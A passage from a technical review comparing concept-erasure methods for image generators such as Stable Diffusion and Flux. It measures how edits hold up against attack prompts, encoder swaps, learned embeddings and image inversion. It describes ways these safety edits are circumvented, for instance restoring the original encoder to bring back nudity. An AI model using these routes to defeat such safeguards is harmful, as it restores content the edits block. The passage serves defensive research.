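The encoder's embedding layer, the lookup table at its start, doesn't have this problem. A token's vector there is the same in every prompt, because the encoder has not yet added information about the token's position or the other words in the prompt. An edit there can leave the starting vectors of preserved words exactly unchanged, though it will still affect any phrase that contains an edited word. *Double Projections* is an alternative to the text-side methods on Stable Diffusion, but it becomes a text-side method itself when applied to Flux, a newer model with a transformer as its denoiser, because there it edits the embedding layers.

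## Swapping the encoder

The text encoder and denoiser of a text-to-image model are separate components, so anyone with the weights can replace one without changing the other. An editor can therefore use one edited encoder in several image models without solving for new weights each time. But anyone with the weights can also undo the edit by restoring the original encoder. Newer models process the prompt with two or three encoders, so if only one is edited, the others can still pass the concept to the denoiser.

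### An edited encoder in a related model

People often customise Stable Diffusion with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a set of small trained matrices added to the model's existing weights. Lee and colleagues took a U-Net with a LoRA meant to make pictures more attractive, and replaced its text encoder with ones from which Diff-QuickFix or HiRM-R had removed "dog" or "frog". They report that both edits still worked in this model. With HiRM-R, the pictures even kept the park and trees that had been behind the dog.

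They also combined the LoRA with U-Nets edited by UCE and MACE, two denoiser-side methods. Both removed the target but also affected other images. UCE changed the pose of a cat, and MACE removed the cat along with the dog. A likely reason is that this LoRA and a denoiser-side edit both change the U-Net and can interfere with each other, while replacing the encoder leaves the LoRA's weights unchanged. The evidence is thin, with only example images for two animals and no scores. A LoRA that also adapted the text encoder would be a harder test.

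AdvUnlearn trains the whole encoder against attack prompts. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to train an encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove nudity. They then moved the encoder, without further training, into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two customised models, DreamShaper and Protogen. The table shows how often attack prompts still produced nudity and how well images matched everyday captions.

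| Image model | Attack success, original encoder | Attack success, edited encoder | CLIP score, original | CLIP score, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.1% | 0.311 | 0.290 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.7% | 16.2% | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | 90.1% | 61.3% | 0.312 | 0.295 |
| Protogen | 83.1% | 43.0% | 0.314 | 0.298 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the edited encoder works as well as in the model it was made for. In DreamShaper, it prevents only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, yet it lowers the CLIP score by nearly as much as before.

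The weaker result probably comes from the customised denoisers. An edit to the encoder changes the vectors a denoiser receives but not how it responds to them, and further training can change that response. A vector that produced a clothed figure in Stable Diffusion 1.4 may produce a nude in a model tuned on different pictures. A compatible encoder therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit will transfer. The edit needs to be tested in every model, and example images from one LoRA are a poor substitute for those tests.

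### What Flux takes from CLIP

Flux.1-dev, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, is much less similar to Stable Diffusion 1.x. Its denoiser is a transformer, but one of its two text encoders is the same type of CLIP encoder as in Stable Diffusion 1.x, so an edited copy of that encoder can be swapped in without changes. Lee and colleagues used Flux.1-dev to test encoders edited with Diff-QuickFix and HiRM-R to remove nudity.

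The table gives the share of images that the NudeNet detector flagged. The attack prompts come from Ring-A-Bell, which searches for wordings that bring back a removed concept. The I2P prompts come from real users.

| Text encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4, attack prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, I2P | Flux, attack prompts | Flux, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 17.80% | 88.4% | 4.49% |
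| Diff-QuickFix | 6.3% | 2.02% | 57.9% | 4.44% |
| HiRM-R | 0.0% | 0.96% | 37.9% | 3.23% |

Diff-QuickFix removes 89% of the flagged images on I2P in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only about 1% in Flux. The flagged share in Flux drops from 4.49% to 4.44%, a difference of two images across 4,703 prompts. HiRM-R removes 28% in Flux, which is still far less than it removes in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets all its text vectors from CLIP. According to Farashah and colleagues, Flux takes only the pooled vector from CLIP, the one at the end-of-text token. Its sequence of token vectors comes from its other encoder, T5-XXL. So when an editor removes "naked" from CLIP, Flux still receives T5's unedited vector for the word.

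The edit's side effects also suggest that Flux depends less on this encoder. On 1,000 everyday captions, Diff-QuickFix lowered the CLIP score by 0.037 in Stable Diffusion but by only 0.002 in Flux. Because the edit's benefit is also smaller in Flux, the smaller drop doesn't show that the edit has become more precise.

HiRM-R's advantage may come from where it sets its target. It trains the last block's output at every position, including the one that supplies the pooled vector. Diff-QuickFix sets a value in the first layer, and eleven more blocks process the result before it reaches Flux. Lee and colleagues conclude that strong transfer is a distinct advantage of HiRM, but ReFACT and EMCID might also transfer better than Diff-QuickFix, because both search for a value that brings the end-of-text vector close to a target. That would be worth testing, though neither method could change T5's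 output.

Both edits help more on the attack prompts than on I2P. Ring-A-Bell searches for text whose encoded vectors resemble those of the concept, and it originally targeted models with a CLIP encoder. Its prompts may therefore rely on CLIP more than ordinary sentences do, and T5 encodes ordinary sentences well. If so, the I2P results better indicate how Flux would behave with real users.

Two measurement problems make the exact figures uncertain. The percentages for the attack prompts are consistent with a set of only 95 prompts, so the gap between Diff-QuickFix and HiRM-R in Flux would be 19 images. NudeNet also raises many false alarms on Flux images. Farashah and colleagues found that it flagged clothed people for a bare midriff or shoulder, perhaps because Flux draws skin more realistically. On one set of attack prompts, it flagged 67.9% of the unedited model's images, while LlavaGuard,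 a vision-language model trained to judge safety, rated only 11.5% unsafe. False alarms that persist after an edit would make the edit look weaker than it is, and could hide part of its effect on I2P, where few Flux images are flagged even before editing.

A closed-form edit to the denoiser did little better. Lee and colleagues applied UCE to Flux with its default settings, and NudeNet still flagged 65.3% of the images from the attack prompts and 3.27% of those from I2P. UCE did worse than Diff-QuickFix on the attack prompts but better on I2P. Flux lacks the separate cross-attention layers that UCE was designed to edit. The newer architecture therefore weakens both types of closed-form edit, but for different reasons.

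### Putting the original encoder back

Restoring the original text encoder reverses a text-side edit without training or a specially crafted prompt. The edit never changed the denoiser, so the restored model has the same weights as the unedited one and produces the same image from the same prompt and starting noise. This holds for any text-side edit, whether the editor solved for the new weights or trained them.

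The original encoder is also easy to find. For Stable Diffusion 1.x, it is in OpenAI's release of CLIP and in any unedited copy of the model. The swap could even happen by accident, if someone downloaded an edited model, kept only its denoiser and let their software supply the standard encoder.

Someone can reverse an edit to the denoiser in the same way, by restoring the original denoiser. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the denoiser has about seven times as many parameters as the text encoder, so it takes longer to download, but replacing it requires no more skill. When the unedited model is already public, anyone who has the weights can restore the concept, whichever component was edited.

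Where the edit is made matters more when the unedited model has never been public. Suppose a company trains its own denoiser to work with the standard CLIP encoder, erases a concept and publishes only the edited model. Editing the encoder is a poor choice for such a release, because anyone can replace it with the public CLIP encoder, and the published denoiser still has everything it learned. If the company edits the denoiser instead, no unedited copy exists outside the company, and an outsider would have to teach the model the concept again. The company could prevent the swap by training its own encoder and keeping the unedited version private, but the edited encoder would then no longer work with other people's models.

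Subtracting the public weights from the edited ones also reveals the edit. After a single ReFACT edit, the difference is a rank-one matrix in one layer and zero everywhere else. An attacker could use this to restore only the weight matrix that was changed, and an auditor could use it to check that the edit is still in place.

Swapping the encoder requires access to the weights. Users of a hosted service only send prompts and receive images, so they cannot replace an edited text encoder any more than an edited denoiser. They can only get around the edit by finding a prompt that still produces the concept.

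In their tests of AdvUnlearn, Zhang and colleagues ran each denoiser with both the original encoder and the AdvUnlearn encoder. Restoring the original in Stable Diffusion 1.5 raises the attack success rate from 16.2% to 95.7%. In Flux, it returns the share of flagged images from 37.9% to 88.4%. Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who modify the weights from their tests, including those who fine-tune an edited model to recover a concept. If the original encoder is public, an attacker would not need fine-tuning to undo a text encoder edit, because they could swap the original back in.

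### Models with several encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.x is unusually simple in having only one text encoder. The table lists the text encoders in some later open models, according to Basu and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues. The name after "CLIP" indicates the encoder's size.

| Model | CLIP encoders | Other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP-L | None |
| SDXL | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | None |
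| DeepFloyd | None | T5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | T5-XXL |
| Flux.1-dev | CLIP-L (pooled vector only) | T5-XXL |

Some more recent open models do not use CLIP. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, both from 2025, encode the prompt with a language model that also accepts images, so an edited CLIP encoder cannot be swapped into them.

For SDXL, an editor can solve the problem separately for each encoder, as EMCID's released code does. The two encoders have different keys and values, so a solution for one doesn't work in the other. Basu and colleagues' alternative, LocoEdit, changes only a few of the denoiser's 70 cross-attention layers. It edits three layers starting at layer 45 for styles and facts, and five starting at layer 15 for objects. The advantage of editing these layers is that they come after both encoders.

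This approach was harder to use in DeepFloyd because the relevant layers changed with the prompt. Facts about "The British Monarch" depended on three layers starting at layer 6, while those about "The President of the United States" depended on layers starting at layer 12. The editor would have to search for the right layers again for each fact.

The closed-form equations could also edit matrices in T5, but the keys are difficult to choose. Because T5's attention works in both directions, "house" in "a house in the style of Van Gogh" can pick up the painter's name in the first block. By the time an editor changes that block's MLP output at "Gogh", as ReFACT might, attention has already copied information about the name to all the other words, and none of those copies has the same key as "Gogh". The editor would have to add keys for many positions, or edit the attention output before the copies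 spread further.

Gradient training avoids this choice because it can set a target for every token at once and let the optimiser find the weights. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, trained each of Flux's encoders separately with their method, DES, using the same settings as for Stable Diffusion. They report that attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time, 76.5% less often than against EraseAnything, which fine-tunes attention layers in Flux's denoiser. That implies a rate of about 40% for EraseAnything.

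Farashah and colleagues did the same with TEA in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, training a separate discriminator for each of the three encoders. Across three sets of attack prompts, the average success rate fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, and the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 32.3 to 31.1.

The edited CLIP-L and T5 encoders were then moved into Flux without further training. The table shows the share of images that each judge counted as successful attacks.

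| Attack prompts | NudeNet, original | NudeNet, TEA | LlavaGuard, original | LlavaGuard, TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 0.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |

An edit can transfer well to Flux when it covers both of Flux's text encoders. By LlavaGuard's ratings, TEA removed at least 96% of the unsafe images on two of the sets and about two thirds on the third.

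T5 may not explain the improvement over Lee and colleagues' results, because the two experiments also differ in their training methods, prompts and detector settings. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, TEA even reduced NudeNet's count by a smaller proportion than HiRM-R did, though HiRM-R changed only CLIP. Moving TEA's CLIP and T5 encoders into Flux one at a time would show how much each contributes.

There is much less evidence on closed-form edits. ReFACT, Diff-QuickFix and EMCID were developed for CLIP. The Double Projections edit to Flux changes only the embedding layers. In the closest test on a language-model encoder, Gao and colleagues used MEMIT and similar editors, which usually left the pictures unchanged. A search like EMCID's, which checks the effect on the denoiser, might do better.

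### Edits on both sides

Someone who can't edit every encoder can also change the denoiser. Lee and colleagues combined the HiRM-R encoder with three methods that fine-tune the denoiser in Flux. Each cell below gives the share of flagged images with the original CLIP encoder, followed by the share with the HiRM-R encoder.

| Denoiser | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% → 37.9% | 25.4% → 9.7% | 4.49% → 3.23% |
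| ESD | 41.1% → 12.6% | 7.1% → 3.3% | 2.93% → 2.51% |
| Concept Ablation | 11.6% → 3.2% | 3.2% → 4.4% | 1.83% → 1.11% |
| EraseAnything | 29.5% → 3.2% | 6.6% → 2.5% | 2.64% → 1.57% |

The second edit helped in every case except Concept Ablation on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, where the rate rose by twelve images in a thousand, though this could be chance. Adding the new encoder lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions very little, by at most 0.001.

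Lee and colleagues call the effect synergistic, meaning that the two edits strengthen each other. A simple calculation can test this. The HiRM-R encoder alone lets through 43% of the Ring-A-Bell attacks that succeed in the original model. If it also let through 43% of the attacks that get past ESD, the combined rate would be 17.6%, but the measured rate was 12.6%, a difference of about five images. For EraseAnything, the same calculation gives 12.6%, but the measured rate was 3.2%.

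On the other two sets, the same calculation predicts most of the results without assuming any synergy. For EraseAnything on MMA-Diffusion, it gives 2.5%, the same as the measured rate. For ESD on I2P, it gives 2.1%, somewhat lower than the measured 2.5%. The two edits seem to work mostly independently, with an additional benefit against Ring-A-Bell. Combining them is useful even without synergy, because a prompt has to get past both.

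SPEED and HiRM-S both remained effective when combined in Stable Diffusion, where SPEED removed celebrities in the denoiser and HiRM-S removed nudity in the encoder. A classifier recognised the removed celebrities in 3.6% of images, compared with 3.5% for SPEED alone. On I2P, 0.43% of images were flagged, compared with 0.66% for HiRM-S alone.

These combinations did not include Diff-QuickFix. It would probably add little in Flux, because its encoder barely changed Flux's results on I2P. It might be a second barrier that takes little compute in Stable Diffusion 1.x, where the denoiser gets all its text input from CLIP.

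Editing both the text encoder and the denoiser also makes the edit harder to reverse. In the Flux model that combines ESD and HiRM-R, restoring the original CLIP encoder would raise the share of flagged images on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 12.6% to 41.1%. Returning to the original 88.4% would require replacing the denoiser as well.

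## Reaching the concept without its name

Editing the text encoder changes how it represents certain words but leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so the denoiser can still draw the concept if given a suitable input. Users who cannot replace the encoder can still try other prompts. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of Diff-QuickFix, writing that the edit doesn't remove concepts from the U-Net, so an optimised prompt could still produce them. How much protection the edit gives depends on how different a prompt must be from the edited phrase to produce the concept again.

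### Misspellings, titles and places

Basu and colleagues tested Diff-QuickFix on a few everyday variations in prompt wording. After they removed "Van Gogh", the edit also worked for the misspelling "van gog" and for most paraphrases, such as "A house in the style of Dutch artist with one ear". It failed for "Starry night painting". They also mapped "Eiffel Tower" to "Taj Mahal", but the tower still appeared when prompts described the scenery of Paris.

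The lack of shared tokens can't fully explain this failure, because "Dutch artist with one ear" shares none with "Van Gogh" either. A likelier reason is that the painting's title evokes his style very strongly, while the unedited model may draw little of Van Gogh from a vague description of him. A paraphrase tests an edit only if the unedited model draws the concept from it. The evidence here consists of a few example images.

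EMCID's success with misspellings is better supported, because Xiong and colleagues show that the unedited model still drew similar pictures when the painter's name was misspelled. But the edited model still drew *The Starry Night*, even from the prompt "The Starry Night by Vincent van Gogh", where the title comes before the redirected name and so is unaffected by it.

Erasing the title as a second concept solved this case, and Basu and colleagues expect to handle such exceptions the same way. This works when the editor can list the other names in advance. It works less well for the Eiffel Tower, because the editor would have to change "Paris", which people use in prompts for many other reasons.

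### Concepts without a fixed name

Nudity is harder still, since many innocent-sounding prompts can lead to it. Xiong and colleagues report that EMCID cannot prevent these prompts from producing nude images. They argue that editing the word "nudity" doesn't carry over to all the phrases that evoke it, especially when the edit is only in the text encoder. They give no score for EMCID alone, but UCE removed 65% of the nude images the original model produced from the I2P prompts. When they used EMCID to change 50 other concepts and then added UCE, the reduction was still 64%.

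In tests by Lee and colleagues, Diff-QuickFix removed most of the nudity on I2P, much more than expected from this account of text-side edits. They used nine terms for nudity, so EMCID may have failed as much because it edited one word as because it edited the text encoder. UCE's result also varied between the two papers, from a 65% reduction to 95%.

### Prompts built to defeat an edit

Lee and colleagues also used three sets of attack prompts against models edited to remove nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk tailors its 142 prompts to each model, while MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell use the same prompts for every model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

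| Method | Where it edits | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 78.2% | 67.9% | 95.8% |
| Diff-QuickFix | Text encoder, closed-form | 53.5% | 21.2% | 6.3% |
| HiRM-R | Text encoder, trained | 22.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| HiRM-S | Text encoder, trained | 19.0% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| UCE | Denoiser, closed-form | 35.2% | 11.6% | 6.3% |
| RECE | Denoiser, closed-form | 21.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
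| ESD | Denoiser, trained | 74.7% | 57.4% | 79.0% |

UCE resists the first two sets better than Diff-QuickFix. The gaps, 26 of 142 prompts and 96 of 1,000, are too large to attribute to chance. The two methods do equally well on Ring-A-Bell, though a vision-language model that rated the images for safety from 1 to 5 gave Diff-QuickFix a slightly better average, 4.54 against 4.33.

The part of the model a method edits doesn't fully explain its ranking. ESD edits the denoiser and stops the fewest attacks, while both versions of HiRM edit only the encoder's first block and stop more than UCE does. RECE stops the most attacks of the closed-form methods, but it does much more damage to results on ordinary prompts.

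Diff-QuickFix may be weaker than UCE because its first-layer keys mostly reflect single words, so the edit may have little effect on words outside the nine terms. UCE works on vectors that already include context, where different wordings of the same idea are probably closer together. HiRM's results fit this explanation, since it targets the encoder's final output.

ReFACT and EMCID also take account of the final output when they search for a value, but Lee and colleagues did not test them. All the attacks concern nudity, the concept that Diff-QuickFix handles worst. It might resist similar attacks on an artist's style better.

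### Inputs that skip the prompt

Some image tools accept inputs other than words. A user can supply a learned embedding, which is a vector that represents a made-up word and is trained on reference pictures while the model's weights stay fixed. An image-editing program can also convert an existing picture into the starting noise from which the denoiser reconstructs or changes it.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested both kinds of input on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after removing each of ten everyday objects and animals, such as aeroplanes and cats. They used an object detector to measure how often the removed concept appeared. They compared ESD, UCE and Receler, but tested no text-side edit. Receler trains small add-ons to the denoiser's cross-attention layers, partly on attack prompts.

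| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Attack prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting image converted by the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting image converted by the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

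Weng and colleagues conclude that these methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully removing the concept. The learned embeddings are good evidence for this, although training them on reference pictures also supplies some information about the concept. The starting images are weaker evidence because they already contain the object, so a model with little information about aeroplanes might still reconstruct one from noise that encodes its shape.

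The likely results for a text-side edit are inferred from the architecture, not measured. With an empty prompt, a text-side edit can affect the image only by changing the empty prompt's vectors. If it leaves those unchanged, as a good edit should, the edited model reconstructs exactly the same picture as the unedited one, so the edit gives no protection. UCE gives hardly any protection at 95% either, but ESD gives some when the unedited model has converted the picture.

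A learned embedding normally enters at the encoder's lookup table, so it would still pass through a text-side edit. But the edit redirects only inputs that overlap with its keys, and it leaves the denoiser intact. Training an embedding on the edited model would therefore probably produce one that bypasses the edit, as it did for UCE in 90% of images.

Someone who can send finished text vectors straight to the denoiser can bypass a text-encoder edit by using vectors from an unedited encoder, which has the same effect as restoring the original encoder. If the edit is in the denoiser instead, those vectors still pass through the edited weights.

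### When the prompt still names the concept

One set of experiments seems to contradict these inferences. Lee and colleagues tested HiRM-S on ten objects and three artists' styles. In the completion test, the edited model finishes an image that the unedited model has begun. In the noise test, it generates an image while extra noise disturbs the intermediate steps. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed objects.

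| Method | Completion | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| HiRM-S | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| UCE | 42.7% | 21.9% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 13.0% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 30.7% |

HiRM-S recovers the concept least often of these four, even though its denoiser is unedited. A likely reason is that the prompt still names the concept, so the edited encoder redirects the name and the new text vectors steer the remaining steps towards something else. *M-ErasureBench* similarly found that, with starting images, the concept returned more often when the prompt was empty than when it named the erased object.

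These tests therefore show that a text-side edit can withstand disturbances to the image when the prompt contains the edited words, but they don't show what happens without those words. HiRM-S is also a trained method, not a closed-form edit. Lee and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from earlier work and did not run Diff-QuickFix, ReFACT or EMCID in either test.

### Traces inside edited denoisers

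Edits to the denoiser also leave some of the concept behind. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, audited six methods that change the U-Net, including UCE, ESD and SPEED. They compared the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, for example "cat" and "dog". They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activity into separate features, to find features that responded less to the concept after the edit. They then added the original model's response for about 30 features back into the edited model, without changing its weights or the test prompts.

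In 67 of the 78 combinations of method and concept, the edit had suppressed the concept well enough to audit. In 40 of those 67, the intervention brought the concept back clearly more often than a random intervention of the same kind did. For UCE, nine of thirteen concepts met this criterion. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 cases, but styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in only 14 of 39. Van Gogh's style did not return reliably after any of the audited edits.

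This doesn't prove that the edited models still contained the concepts, because Shi and colleagues supplied information from the original model, and the same intervention could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. They also call the main results exploratory, partly because they reused test scenes while developing the method. For cats after a UCE edit, the success rate was 76% in the main results but only 15% (7 of 48 images) in a fresh test, where the random intervention produced none.

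A text-side edit leaves everything in the denoiser intact, so no such audit is needed to establish what remains there. In their tracing experiments, Basu and colleagues had already brought objects back through the U-Net's internal states without giving the later layers the caption. This suggests that an intervention like Shi and colleagues' would work at least as well after a text-side edit as after a denoiser-side one.

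Shi and colleagues may have tested one text-side edit, in a small pilot on a version of Flux. They removed a dog breed with Double Projections, whose published version for Flux edits the text embedding layers. Their intervention brought the breed back in 11 of 48 images and the random intervention did so in 8, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

### Paraphrases also get past denoiser edits

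Paraphrase is also a problem for edits to the denoiser. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that existing closed-form edits to cross-attention consistently fail to block prompts that evoke a concept without naming it. The paper's revised version, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026), measures the problem with 10,000 variously worded prompts for each of ten concepts. The table shows how often the concept still appeared. CASE is the method the paper proposes.

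| Concept type | Unedited | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 65.5% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 20.7% |
| Fictional characters | 85.5% | 1.1% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| Celebrities | 68.5% | 0.2% | 48.2% | 10.2% |
| Nudity | 37.7% | 19.6% | 26.3% | 1.6% |

UCE almost eliminated the characters and celebrities, but styles and nudity still appeared at more than half their original rates. The weakness in styles resembles Diff-QuickFix's trouble with "Starry night painting" and probably has the same cause, since both methods build their edits from short phrases that name the concept.

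Moon and colleagues tested this idea with a simple classifier. Using the same six prompts for each concept, they represented it either by its text vectors or by the activity of the cross-attention layers during denoising. On new prompts, the second representation recognised the concept about five times as often. CASE uses that activity to find the directions to remove. It replaces each key or value matrix $W$ with $EW$, where

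$$E = I - P_F(I - P_R).$$

Here $P_F$ projects onto directions that are active when the model generates the concept, and $P_R$ onto directions to preserve. UCE's effect on a prompt depends on how much the prompt's vectors overlap with those of the edited phrases. CASE removes the chosen directions from the matrix's output, whichever words produced them. For nudity, CASE preserved neighbouring concepts less well than UCE, so some of its lead comes from a stronger edit.

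Moon and colleagues tested no text-side method, so their figures show that paraphrase is a shared weakness but not which side is more vulnerable to it. Lee and colleagues compare closed-form edits on both sides, and UCE beats Diff-QuickFix on I2P and two of the three attack sets. This is moderate evidence that these two methods differ when the concept is nudity. HiRM's results prevent a general conclusion that text-side edits are easier to evade with prompts.

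When an input bypasses the text encoder, only an edit to the denoiser can affect the resulting image. UCE edits the denoiser but gains little from this in *M-ErasureBench*, perhaps because its equation, like those of the methods that edit the text encoder, starts from the concept's name.
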